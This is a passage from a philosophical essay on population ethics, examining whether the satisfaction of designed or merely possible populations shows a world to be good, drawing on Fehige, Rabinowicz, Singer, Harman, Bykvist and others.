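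Mele's example of Beth does not settle that dispute, because the dean overwrote desires she already had. The two probes are a closer comparison, but people's intuitions about them are less firm. History probably matters to whether a choice is one's own, but these cases do not show that it matters enough to make a joyful life a bad one.

If C's people like C for its concerts and its company, their desires are as much their own as the laundry lover's. Bales's objection fully applies, though, if they like C because their makers want them to and would like a desert just as much if asked to. The openness requirement is harder for C to meet. C fails it if its people cannot seriously consider living differently, even if they think highly of themselves.

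Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that beings who met that requirement would have unpredictable values, which would make them less useful and more dangerous to humans, and suggest that it might be wise never to create them. In *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel (2026) goes further and says that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should have both the capacity and the inclination to rebel if mistreated. The approval of a population designed this way would be more informative, since its failure to rebel would be some evidence that nobody was mistreating it.

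### A being with no earlier self

The reply to all these objections that is hardest to answer is that the makers have wronged nobody. Beth had a life of her own before the dean interfered, and can complain that he took it away. The laundry lover never had any other desires, so there was no earlier person whose wishes her makers overrode. They could have avoided the alleged wrong only by pressing the button for a sculptor, who would have been somebody else, or by pressing nothing. Either way she would not exist, and she is glad that she does.

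One could object that the same robot body could have housed either a sculptor or a launderer, so the launderer did lose something. Petersen answers that if the body were already the person, taking it apart before anyone programmed it would also harm a person, which he finds absurd. He concedes that his reasoning has strange results in other cases. In the fairy tale, the miller's daughter promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin in return for help she needs to marry the king. Without the promise that child would never have been born, so apparently it cannot complain of being promised away.

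Bales holds that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm on balance and still act wrongly. In a case from Gregory Kavka, a couple conceives a child solely to sell it into slavery. Most people condemn this even if the child's life is better than no life. Bales explains this judgement with Doran Smolkin's account, on which we can wrong someone by giving her a life that lacks central goods needed for flourishing. He counts autonomy among those goods.

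These examples show that harm is not necessary for wrongdoing, but neither closely matches the laundry lover. The husband overrode a choice his wife had made, and the enslaved child will presumably want freedom and suffer for lack of it. Without such frustrated wants, only Smolkin's claim remains, that a life without autonomy lacks something important even if the person living it does not care. That may well be true, but it is an objective-list claim about welfare, of a kind that hedonists and simple desire theorists already reject.

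The reply is therefore a serious defence of the makers, but it gives much less support to the certification claim. If a defendant ordered a juror from the Person-o-Matic who loved acquitting him above all else, the juror would have no earlier self who could complain, and might be delighted to exist. The juror's vote would still be no evidence about whether the defendant was guilty. Likewise, even if C's makers wronged none of its people, the approval they designed may be no evidence that C is good. Whether the world is better for containing such people is a further question, and the fact that their existence depends on the makers' choice matters there too.

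### Changing the world or changing the want

Someone who thinks satisfaction is what makes a world good can set aside the example of the juror, because her view doesn't rely on approval as evidence. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke explains what follows for a preference utilitarian who aims to maximise satisfaction.

A preference can be satisfied by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Suppose Clara wants a wood behind her house, with a strength of 5, but there is only a car park. She also wants quiet, with a strength of 3, and has it. Her satisfied preferences add up to 3. Planting the wood would raise the total to 8, and so would replacing her wish for a wood with an equally strong preference for the car park. Under a rule that counts only satisfaction, the two results are equally good, and the better choice is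 whichever takes fewer resources.

Changing a preference is sometimes better than trying to satisfy it. In Zinke's example, a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, and her parents do well to interest her in painting or sport. In another, a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and he wants the sea while she wants the mountains, so they can't both get what they want unless one of them comes to want something different.

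Zinke argues that people's preferences about their own preferences would not prevent something worse. Clara may want nobody to tamper with her love of woods, but someone could remove that wish first, and then the love of woods, without leaving any preference unsatisfied. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone plugged into the machine will passionately want it to be even. The rule implies that we should plug everybody in, whether or not they now agree.

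To avoid this, Zinke considers adding the principle that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when we can't satisfy them. This gives plausible results for Clara and for the singer, but Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, because its appeal seems to come from the value of autonomy or of people forming their own preferences. If satisfaction is the only good, a preference someone already has deserves no priority over one that others could give her.

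Even with that principle, the rule would give no guidance to the makers of world C. It gives priority to existing preferences, and C's people have none before they are created. The makers can plant forests and create people who love them, or lay plastic turf and create people who love that. If the preferences are equally strong and equally well satisfied, the two plans produce the same total satisfaction.

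## Whether creating satisfied beings makes a world better

The makers of world C could also have created nobody. Step 3 of the argument, that a world whose members are well off is good, suggests that adding satisfied people to an empty planet makes it better. But those people had no wants before they existed, so one can accept that they are well off and still doubt that creating them made the universe better.

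Decisions about conceiving a child, abortion and killing affect which wants will exist, as well as whether people get what they want. Several philosophers discuss these decisions in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998). Preference utilitarians find such decisions especially difficult, because they first have to say what is valuable about a satisfied want.

### The forest or the wish for it

Suppose people want the rainforest to survive for its own sake, and it does. The good thing about this might be that people got what they wanted, or it might be the forest's survival. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg disagree about which it is. Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, which says that value lies in the satisfaction of preferences, whatever they are for. Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, which says that value lies in the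 things people prefer, such as the forest's survival. Van Weelden drew the same distinction when he said that what is good for Ronnie is the dancing itself, but he was discussing what is good for one person, while Rabinowicz and Österberg are discussing what is good overall.

*Värde grundat på preferens* (Rabinowicz 1996), a shorter version in Swedish, links each interpretation to a different picture of the ideal utilitarian. On the spectator model, she steps back from her own concerns and wishes everyone well. She need not want what they want, just as a nurse with no interest in football may hope for a patient's sake that his team wins. On the participant model, she imagines herself in each person's position and takes over that person's preferences. If she takes over a conservationist's love of the forest, she cares about the forest itself. Simplifying heavily, Rabinowicz traces the participant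 model to Hume, who based morality on sympathy, and the spectator model to Kant, who denied that the things people happen to want have unconditional value.

The participant model leads fairly naturally to the object interpretation, but McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubt that the spectator model leads to the satisfaction interpretation. If a spectator is so detached that she sees no value in forests, they ask, why should she still care whether people get the forests they want? They suggest a simpler origin for the satisfaction interpretation. Utilitarians think what matters is how well people's lives go, and some think a life goes well when a person gets what she wants. This explanation is more convincing, and it shows why step 3 seems obvious to many preference utilitarians.

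One of Rabinowicz's several arguments against the satisfaction interpretation concerns motivation. Someone who is curious about the theory of relativity wants to understand it, and may not care about having one more fulfilled want. The satisfaction interpretation therefore places the value in something she was not aiming at. Another argument draws on the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who pointed out that self-love depends on people already wanting particular things. If people wanted only the satisfaction of their preferences, they would have no preferences to satisfy. Rabinowicz objects that the satisfaction interpretation denies value to the things people strive for, yet depends on their continuing to strive for them.

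Rabinowicz also finds it hard to understand how getting what one wants could be the only valuable thing if everything people want is worthless. If plastic birdsong has no value, he doesn't see how satisfying a great many wishes for it could add up to a good world. He allows that getting what one wants might be one value among others. A defender of Österberg can reply that people often give presents they find ugly because the recipient likes them, and that the value of doing so isn't mysterious. The reply has some force, but the present also gives the recipient pleasure, which may be what makes it worth giving.

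### Wants about worlds where nobody shares them

A common objection to preference utilitarianism is that forests would lose their value if people stopped caring about them. Rabinowicz thinks this is a problem only for the satisfaction interpretation. People today can want the rainforest to survive even in a case where nobody would care whether it did. On his version of the object interpretation, value depends on the preferences people actually have about such a case, not those they would have in it. The forest therefore keeps its value in a world where nobody cares about it.

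He illustrates this with an umbrella that is one metre long. If people had adopted a longer standard for the metre, they would have called the umbrella shorter than a metre, but its length would have been the same. Similarly, he holds, actual preferences determine which things are valuable, and those things are valuable in every possible world, even worlds whose people prefer something else.

This could matter a great deal for a successor population. If people today want living forests to exist whether or not anyone will miss them, Barry's world of plastic trees has lost something valuable, even though all its inhabitants are satisfied. Our wants could then determine the value of worlds where nobody shares them. A theory that seems to defer to whatever people want would then support the present standard over the own-lights standard.

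The result depends on what people today want. If they value forests only for visitors' enjoyment, then on this theory a world of people who don't enjoy forests loses nothing when the forests disappear. It is also unclear whose preferences count as actual. Rabinowicz contrasts real people with merely hypothetical ones, and on a natural reading, future people who will in fact exist are real. If C comes about, its people's preferences will count too. The makers cannot settle the matter beforehand by consulting actual preferences, because their choice helps determine which preferences will be actual.

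Rabinowicz admits that he can hardly justify giving priority to actual people. He compares this priority to our lack of concern about terrible suffering in merely possible worlds, and says it may be a brute fact that the line between the real and the unreal matters. Sven Danielsson objects that if the same things would be valuable whatever people preferred, value does not seem to depend on preferences. In reply, Rabinowicz allows that values are relative to whichever world one treats as actual. If one then treats C as actual, the preferences of C's people determine what is valuable in every world, including H.

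Van Roojen (1996) argues that the object interpretation may not be a form of utilitarianism. Defenders of the satisfaction interpretation seem to care about people's welfare, which they think consists in getting what one wants. Defenders of the object interpretation seem to take preferences seriously in a different way, by treating people as the best judges of what is valuable. If only actual preferences count, the object interpretation could recommend giving people in another situation things that none of them wants. McNaughton and Garrard give the extreme case in which actual people prefer a world without sentient beings. On this interpretation, such a world would be valuable even though it satisfied nobody.

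Van Roojen suggests two ways to make the object interpretation utilitarian. Perhaps everyone who was fully informed and thinking clearly would agree that only human well-being is valuable in itself. Or perhaps a person's good consists of what she wants, so that anyone who cared about her would want it for her sake. Either way, he argues, there is no longer a good reason to count only actual preferences. A benevolent person who thought about a world with different inhabitants would want what those inhabitants want for themselves.

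So the only version that lets us overrule C's people is probably not utilitarian. An opponent of step 3 can still use it, since she need not be a utilitarian, but she should say openly that she objects to something other than how well C's people live.

### Satisfied wants and absent wants

Step 3 is more plausible on the satisfaction interpretation, but even then, creating satisfied people may add nothing. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. He then argues for a view he calls antifrustrationism, that a satisfied preference is, other things being equal, exactly as good as no preference. On this view we should satisfy the preferences people have, but we do no good by creating extra preferences and satisfying those.

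In one of Christoph Fehige's examples, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour.

Ordinary preference utilitarianism scores a satisfied want of strength 5 at 5, while Fehige's view scores it at 0, the same as an absent want. Fehige's view scores a frustrated want of that strength at −5. Clara wants a wood behind her house with a strength of 5 but has a car park instead, so her want scores −5. Planting the wood would raise her score to 0, and so would replacing her wish with a passion for the car park.

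Zinke's rule of maximising satisfaction gives people a reason to create strong new preferences for whatever is already the case. Fehige's view does not, but it still treats removing Clara's wish as no worse than fulfilling it, so it does not explain what is wrong with tampering with preferences.

Fehige's view is more troubling when applied to whole lives. A person who gets everything she wants scores 0, the same as if she had never existed. If a thousand of her wants are fulfilled and one is frustrated, she scores below 0, so considering her preferences alone, it would have been better if she had never existed. Most people find this incredible, because they think a long and joyful life with one boring afternoon is much better than no life at all.

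People already alive want children and want humanity to continue, so ending the species would frustrate those wants. This can soften the consequence, but only while people with such wants exist. It does not show that filling an empty planet with contented people is good.

A hedonist can accept what Fehige says about Kate and reject his conclusion about happy lives. Kate gets no joy from the red tree. If the pill also made her delighted whenever she thought of the tree, her gain would be the delight, not the satisfied want. Antifrustrationism therefore seriously threatens step 3 if C's people are satisfied only in the sense that their world matches their wants, but much less so if they also enjoy their lives and pleasure is good in itself.

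### Singer on replacing one being with another

Peter Singer faced the same issue when he wrote about killing animals. In 1896 the critic Leslie Stephen remarked that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since there would be hardly any pigs without it. If creating a contented pig is good, a farmer who painlessly kills one and raises another just as contented seems to have made up for the loss. Philosophers then call the pig replaceable.

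In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer rejected Stephen's argument because it treats existence as a benefit to an animal that does not yet exist. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he instead accepted that animals with no sense of their own future could be replaceable, but denied that self-aware beings are, because killing them frustrates their desires for the future.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1980 that this would not protect self-aware beings. If satisfying preferences is good, a new person's satisfied preferences could outweigh the frustrated preferences of the person who was killed. In his reply, *Right to Life?*, Singer compared morality to a ledger in which creating a preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit. On this view, a new person's satisfied preferences cannot make up for killing someone else.

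On the ledger view, people are not replaceable, but the view has the same drawback as Fehige's. Nearly everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied, so having a child would make the ledger worse even if the child's life was wonderful. Singer came to think this was a serious problem. In the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*, he compared a universe with no sentient life to one whose people have rich but imperfect lives. He judged the second universe better, though this meant giving weight to something besides preferences.

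Singer went further in a 2013 essay with Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage, which Bramble quotes in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (2023). They wrote that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations, which would be worse than billions of painful deaths. The following year, Singer and de Lazari-Radek defended hedonism, which counts a pleasant life as good from the start.

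Denying that new happy lives add value avoids the problem of replacement. If they do add value, then creating a new population can in principle make up for the loss of an existing one, and a slightly happier replacement would be an improvement. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued on such grounds that humanity should make way for artificial minds if their lives would be better than those of our descendants. One can object that killing people wrongs them even when it doesn't lower the total value. This is a reason not to kill them, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting world would be worse.

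### Ten million people or a billion simple beings

How much a satisfied population adds also depends on how one counts its members. Suppose a small world contains ten million people with rich and varied lives, each at welfare 80. A crowded world contains a billion beings who each want only one small thing, such as for the lamp in front of them to be green. Every lamp is green, so each being is at welfare 1.

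| | Small world | Crowded world | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 800 million | 1,000 million | 0 |
| Average view | 80 | 1 | Undefined |
| Critical-level view, with a level of 5 | 750 million | −4,000 million | 0 |
| Fehige's view | Below 0 if anyone has a frustrated want | 0 | 0 |

On the total view, the crowded world is better by 200 million. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, gives the general form of this result, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population, however well off, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, imagined that the people in the enormous population never suffer but have only muzak and potatoes. On the total view, enough such lives make up for any loss of quality.

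The average view ranks the small world higher, because its average welfare is 80 and the large world's is 1. But this view has an odd consequence too, since it would rank a world with only one person, at welfare 81, above the world of ten million people at 80.

With a critical level of 5, each person in the small world contributes 75 and each being in the crowded world contributes −4, so the small world ranks far higher. Even a critical level of 0.21 would put it ahead. But at a level of 5, the crowded world scores 4,000 million below an empty one, although every being in it has a life slightly worth living. Someone who uses a critical level has to explain how adding lives that are good for those who live them can make things so much worse.

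The billion beings have no frustrated wants, so on Fehige's view their world is equal in value to an empty one. The people in the small world probably have many frustrated wants, since rich lives include failed projects and unreturned love. If so, Fehige's view ranks the crowded world above the small one because it contains less frustration. The total view gives the same ranking, but because the crowded world contains more satisfaction.

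Someone can find the crowded world worse than the small one and still accept that the crowded world's inhabitants are content. They may even be more completely satisfied than the people in the small world. Makers who wanted a satisfied population could easily get one by giving its members very few wants. If step 3 means only that such a world is better than nothing, the total view supports it and the critical-level view used here does not. But step 4 compares the world with an alternative, and neither a high proportion of satisfied wants nor a large number of them is enough to establish it.

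### Whether the universe loses anything when nobody is born

People usually test the theories in the table against cases in which future lives are at stake. Many of these cases come from longtermists, who think that improving the very long-term future is one of the most important moral priorities of our time. According to Bramble, their central idea is that each additional happy being makes the world better in itself.

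He describes two cases that longtermists use to support it. In Parfit's, a war that kills 99% of humanity is much worse than peace, but a war that kills everyone is worse than that by an even larger margin. The deaths of the last 1% do not seem to explain that margin. In a case from Larry Temkin, everyone can take a pill that gives them 120 wonderful years instead of 80 but ends humanity with their generation. The pill would be better for each person who took it, yet most people think taking it would be terrible. Longtermists infer that the lives that never happen are a great loss.

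Bramble replies with a case he calls Utopian Extinction. Far in the future, everyone's life is as good as it can be, and there is nothing left to discover or achieve. The people unanimously decide to have no children, and humanity ends. Bramble sees nothing to regret in this, although it prevents as many happy lives as the other extinctions. He also imagines a wand that could create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody will ever reach. He thinks that someone who chooses not to use the wand has not done anything bad.

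In his view, the extinctions that trouble us are extremely sad, but they are bad only because they harm the last generation. Similarly, when an old woman with no living friends or relatives dies, it is sad if someone throws out her treasured possessions, but doing so makes nothing worse.

Utopian Extinction is good evidence that the number of missing people does not fully explain our reaction to other extinctions. We may also mind that projects are left unfinished. The wand example is less persuasive, because one can fail to do something good without doing anything bad. A better test is to suppose that the trillions of beings appeared by themselves. Many people would think this made the universe better, even if nobody had a duty to bring it about.

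Longtermists also argue from the case of miserable beings. If a wand created trillions of beings in agony, nearly everyone would agree that the universe was worse, even though none of those beings had been better off before. It seems to follow that adding happy beings makes the universe better. But Fehige's view can explain why the two cases might differ, since beings in agony have a desperate and frustrated want for it to stop. One can therefore reject this argument for adding happy beings, but doing so on Fehige's view means also accepting his verdict about the joyful life with one boring afternoon.

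### The non-identity problem

A defender of C might avoid these questions about totals and ask who has been harmed. Suppose the makers can create a thousand people at welfare 60 or a different thousand at welfare 30, and they choose the second group because it is less trouble. The people at 30 have lives worth living and are glad to exist. An argument that the makers have not made things worse goes as follows.

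1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. The people at 30 would not have existed otherwise, and their lives are worth living, so the outcome is not worse for them.
3. It is not worse for anyone else.
4. Therefore, the outcome is not worse.

The conclusion is hard to believe, but it is also hard to say which premise is false. This is called the non-identity problem because different people would exist depending on the choice. It arises in ordinary policy as well as in laboratories, as Parfit's example of Depletion shows.

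One response, which David Boonin defends, is to accept that it is permissible to create people with flawed lives when those same people could not have had better ones. Another is to reject the first premise, which conflicts with Parfit's principle about equal numbers and with the total, average and critical-level views. All of them rank the thousand people at 60 above the thousand at 30.

The absence of complaints cannot show that the world at 30 is as good as the world at 60. People often argue that nothing is wrong with the world at 30 because its people are glad to exist and have no complaint against their makers. They may well have no complaint, since a complaint usually requires that someone was wronged or left worse off than she could have been, and these people could not have been at 60. But the thousand people at 60 would have had no complaint either.

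The absence of complaints cannot show that a world is good. An empty world contains nobody who could complain, but few people would call it good for that reason. Complaints come from particular people, while a world's value may depend on who else could have lived in it, or on things its inhabitants don't miss, such as forests. The world's makers might therefore have wronged no one and still have chosen the worse world.

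### Approval without benefit

Being glad to exist may show little about whether existence is good for us. In *Pessimism and Procreation*, Pallies considers the hypothesis that existence is bad for us, and that most people would be better off never having existed. He does not claim that it is true, but thinks it less absurd than it sounds, partly because few of us know whether the small discomforts of our days outweigh the pleasures. He argues that even if the hypothesis is true, respect for the attitudes of future people can often make it permissible to create them.

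Pallies's main example involves a meteor shower. A woman would like to watch it with her father, who is ill and asleep. Waking him would worsen his symptoms and make him sleep through a sunrise they would have enjoyed just as much, so he would be worse off on balance. But she has good reason to think he will be glad she woke him, even when he knows all this. Pallies thinks it is permissible for her to wake him. The harm to her father is a reason against it, but his expected approval weakens that reason.

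Approval has this effect only if the daughter is justified in expecting it and the suffering is not too great compared with how much her father cares about meteors. His approval also counts for little if he is glad only because he doesn't know how it harmed him, or because he hates himself and welcomes pain.

Pallies argues that many parents meet these conditions. In surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, most were at least moderately satisfied with their lives, which suggests that most people approve of existing. Their approval is also serious, since existing is necessary for everything else they care about.

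One might object that evolution has biased people in favour of their own lives. Pallies replies that bias undermines beliefs more than it undermines approval. A father at a gymnastics competition may be too biased to judge whether his daughter's routine was the best, but he does nothing wrong by cheering for it most warmly. In another case, hospital staff nearly swap two babies. The swap would have given one of them a better life, with kinder friends and more fulfilling work. As an adult, she may still reasonably be glad that it never happened, because she loves the friends she has and would never have met them in the other life.

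This may be a good argument that creating someone is permissible, but it weakens the inference from people's gladness to the goodness of their lives. If people can reasonably approve of a life that is worse for them than another life, or even worse than none, their approval is weak evidence that the life is good for them. Pallies himself draws this conclusion about people who are glad to be alive. He also treats expected approval as weakening the reason against creating someone, not as a reason in favour, although some philosophers do count future gladness in favour of a choice.

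The argument is harder to apply when the makers can design the approval. They could easily be justified in expecting C's people to be glad they exist, since they would have made sure of it, and that gladness might be deep and free of factual mistakes. Pallies thinks approval is inappropriate when a life is massively worse than nonexistence, but his conditions might still permit makers to create people whose lives were moderately bad for them, provided the makers also made them fond of being alive. Williams's principle about acceptance also suggests that if the makers produced the approval to excuse what they were doing, it should not weaken the reason against doing it.

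## When each world is preferred by its own people

Step 4 of the argument is that if one world's people are at least as satisfied as another's, their world is at least as good, so moving to it loses nothing. Worlds H and C are a hard case for this step because each population prefers its own world. H's people rate H at 8 and C at 3, while C's people rate C at 9 and H at 4. Suppose a council of people alive today can settle an empty planet as either H or C, and its members share the tastes of H's people.

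The council might decide to create whichever world its inhabitants will prefer, but this rule supports both, because each world's inhabitants will prefer their own. The planet has room for only one, and the rule gives the council no reason to pick one over the other.

The difference between C's 9 and H's 8 can break the tie only if a point means the same to both populations, but research on surveys shows that people can use the same scale differently. If H's people had grown up marking generously and added 1.5 to every rating, they would rate H at 9.5 and C at 4.5. H would then lead 9.5 to 9, although nobody's life or preferences had changed. Comparing the strength of the two preferences does not help either. Each population rates its own world five points higher, but five points might express a mild preference in one population and a passionate one in the other.

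### Being glad afterwards

A single person can be in the council's position if her choice will change what she wants. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines how people use predictions about their later attitudes in such choices. Someone deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema may realise that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and conclude that she should. This looks like good reasoning. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, which need not involve feeling happy.

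The same reasoning is less convincing in two of Harman's other cases. In one, parents can give their deaf baby, Stevie, a cochlear implant that would let him understand speech. If they decline, deafness will shape his character, interests and friendships. He will probably grow up happy, and his parents will love the man he has become and be glad they declined. In the other, a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows that this would make it much harder to get a good education, but also that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant and the girl should wait. It is controversial to assume that being deaf is worse, as Harman acknowledges, but few people would dispute her advice to the girl.

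Harman sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, such as a drug that makes people delighted with terrible decisions. But the young mother may know that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and still reasonably be glad that her child exists.

The reasoning can support both options, which is a sign that it is faulty. If the girl waits until her twenties, she will have a different child, whom Harman calls Tommy, and will be glad she waited because otherwise she would never have had him. She can therefore argue from her future gladness both that she should conceive now and that she should wait. A defender could draw the weaker conclusion that both choices are reasonable, since people do say "you can't go wrong" when every option will please them. Harman rejects this too, because having a baby at fourteen is unreasonable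 however glad the girl would be later. Similarly, the council can't conclude that H and C are both acceptable just because each would have contented inhabitants.

Asking which choice would make a person gladder does not help either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and only just makes ends meet. A fifth would make her and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows she should not have one. But if she did, she would be intensely glad to have the child, while if she did not, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent. The difference reflects how strongly she would love the child, not which decision was better. So even if the council established that C's people were more enthusiastic about C than H's people were about H, it would still need to know why before concluding that C was better.

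### How a later preference can be reasonable and still mislead

Harman thinks people who reason this way may be relying on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, and that she will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge values.

Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. Suppose a woman knows that tomorrow she will have at least as much evidence as she has today and will reasonably be 80% confident of rain on Sunday. It seems that she should already be 80% confident. Harman suggests that the principle might hold because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same.

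In her view, reasonable preferences can depend on whom a person loves, which changes over time, and need not always aim at what is best. When the girl is deciding, there is no child for her to love, so she has no good reason to prefer a future that will be so much worse. Years later, her love for her child makes it reasonable to prefer the life that includes him. She hasn't learned anything since that shows the decision was right. Her preference is reasonable when she has it but would have been unreasonable when she was deciding, so Reflection for Desires is false.

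Later gladness can still be evidence of a good choice. The same benefits that will make the writer glad to have worked on the paper also make working on it the right choice. Harman therefore treats the prediction "I'll be glad I did it" as a reason to think a choice is right, but one that other facts can defeat, such as love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

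In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that a mother who affirms her child's existence unconditionally is also committed to affirming whatever was necessary for the child to exist. If she conceived at fourteen, she cannot wish, all things considered, that she had waited. She can still judge that conceiving so young was a mistake, and her affirmation does not justify the decision in retrospect. Wallace thinks that many people are in a similar position, because the lives they value depend on past and present injustices that they have every reason to deplore.

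C's people might be in this position too. If they owe their existence to a decision to destroy every forest, their love for one another may leave them unable to regret the destruction on balance, even if they admit it was wrong. An observer who heard only that they would not undo the decision might mistake their attachment to the people who exist because of it for a defence of the decision.

### When somebody else does the judging

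The young mother judges a decision about her own life, but C's people would be judging a decision the council made for them. Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) examines choices that shape another person's values, mainly parents' choices for their children. She gives the story of an old circus clown from the Fratellini family who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father might have predicted this gratitude, but almost everyone thinks he was wrong to break his son's legs.

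A parent who says "you'll be glad I did it" is usually trying to show that the action is a permissible way to treat the child, not that it will lead to the best outcome. Howard argues that the child's predicted gladness is never enough to show this on its own, but it can help if the parent also considers how the child would feel if the parent chose differently. If the clown's father breaks the boy's legs, the boy may become glad only because he has few other options. If the father doesn't break them, the boy will reasonably be glad of that. Together, the two predictions support leaving his legs alone.

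Stevie's mother gets no such answer, because Howard thinks Stevie would reasonably be glad whichever choice his mother made. Howard does not infer that the options are equally good, and thinks the mother has to keep deliberating on other grounds. Howard also rejects choosing the option that would leave the child gladder, because the parent's decision changes the values by which the child will judge it. The council is in the same position as Stevie's mother, provided that C's people are content for good reasons.

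The council also can't ask which world would be better for the inhabitants, because H's people and C's people are different people. Stevie's mother can ask which life would be better for him, since he will exist whichever option she chooses. Even the girl can ask what would be better for herself, whatever she thinks about the two possible children. She can reasonably give some weight to her later attitudes, since she will be the one who has them. The council's members will never come to see things as C's people do, so they can't defer to C's people as later versions of themselves.

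C's people may also have the attachments that Harman counts as defeaters. They presumably love one another, and may find it hard to imagine longing for a forest. But H's people and the council have attachments too. If attachment is a reason to discount the 9 that C's people give C, it is also a reason to discount the 8 that H's people give H.

In a later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015), she argues that such attachments don't make people's testimony about their own lives worthless. Discussing the reasons for a person's judgement can show whether she thinks her life is better than the alternative or is merely glad to be who she is. The council could ask each population which world it would choose for a colony of strangers whose tastes had not yet formed. If C's people were indifferent, their 9 would probably reflect attachment to their own lives.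 If they still chose C, they would seem to hold a view about what makes a world good. But H's people might hold the opposite view just as sincerely, leaving the council with a disagreement about values.

### Counting attitudes that exist either way

One response is to ignore any approval that depends on the choice. C's people will approve of C only if the council creates them, so using their approval to justify creating them seems circular. Only the council's attitudes exist whichever world it creates, and the council prefers H to C by 8 to 3.

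*Choosing to be changed* gives a reason for relying on present values when one person's choice will transform her. In its main example, Julia, a doctor, is considering volunteering in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what working there would be like or how it would change her. But she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and she can act on those values with integrity however she turns out. The paper adds that a person's reasons should often be acceptable to those the choice directly affects, which a rule that counts only the council's attitudes does not require.

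This is a serious fault. Suppose C's people would hate every day of their lives. Their hatred also depends on the choice, so the rule would exclude it, and their misery would count against C only if the council happened to care about it. It is hard to justify counting the suffering a choice would produce but not the satisfaction. Someone who wants to treat them differently needs a view such as Fehige's, on which frustrated wants are bad but satisfied wants are only neutral.

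Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, raises a related objection to relying on comparisons a person would make in either of two lives. He gives each of her possible selves a row of ratings, positive for a life she favours, negative for one she disfavours and zero for indifference.

| | Rating of life 1 | Rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | −20 | −20 |
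| If she leads life 2 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a person would be indifferent between life 1 and life 2 whichever she led. If all that counted was this attitude, which she would have in both lives, the lives would be equally good for her. But she would hate leading life 1 and love leading life 2.

Even a unanimous preference can be misleading. In another of Bykvist's cases, a woman leading life 1 would rate life 1 at 0 and life 2 at −2. If she led life 2, she would rate life 1 at 8 and life 2 at 6. She would prefer life 1 whichever life she led, but she would be indifferent to life 1 while leading it and would favour life 2 while leading it. Bykvist concludes that life 2 is better for her. So even if the people of two worlds agreed on which was better, their agreement might not show where people were better off.

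Another rule counts the preferences of whoever will actually exist, but the council's choice helps determine who that will be. Bykvist adds that to use such a rule, someone would first have to know what she was going to choose, and would then have nothing left to decide.

### Giving everyone a share

Both of the previous rules leave somebody out, so one might give weight to several sets of attitudes at once. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that people's values can change gradually or abruptly, through outside forces or from within. He has proposed handling a choice that will change someone's values by combining the judgements of their past, present and future selves, much as a committee combines its members' views. He takes a weighted average of the values these selves place on each outcome.

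A council that adapted this idea would have to decide who belonged on the committee. It might give equal weight to both possible populations, or to its own ratings and those of the people who would live in the world it was evaluating. In the second case, H would get 8 from the council and 8 from its people, while C would get 3 and 9.

| Whose ratings count, with equal weight | Average for H | Average for C |
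|---|---|---|
| Both possible populations | 6 | 6 |
| The council and whoever would live in the world | 8 | 6 |
| Both possible populations, with C's ratings halved | 5 | 3.75 |

Giving both populations equal weight produces a tie. If the council counts itself and the eventual inhabitants, H wins, and C would win only if the council gave its own ratings less than one-sixth of the weight. In the last row, a point means half as much to C's people as to H's, so their ratings of 4 and 9 become 2 and 4.5, and H wins even with equal weights. The result depends on the weights and the exchange rate between the scales, and the council cannot get either from the ratings.

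Averaging is more reasonable within one life. A student deciding whether to train as a soldier may be unsure how much weight to give the values she will have afterwards, but both sets of values will be hers. She can look for a compromise she could accept both before and after training. H's people and C's people are different people, and at most one of the two populations will exist on the planet.

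Bykvist objects to letting a person's attitudes in one possible life count towards the value of another life. His table contains ratings of −20 and 20, and averaging each column gives 0 for both lives, although the person would hate one and love the other. Adding more possible selves could also change the ranking of two lives that those selves would never lead. His objection applies most directly to averaging over both possible populations. It has less force against a rule about what to do than against a measure of how well a life goes, because the council might have reason to respect attitudes that don't affect anyone's welfare.

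### How people feel about the life they lead

Bykvist's own solution is to compare how a person would feel about each life while leading it. In his table, life 2 is better for her because she would love leading it and would hate leading life 1. Her attitude to a life while leading the other one does not affect how well off she would be in that life. He gives the example of a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. The better life for him is the one he would favour more strongly while living it.

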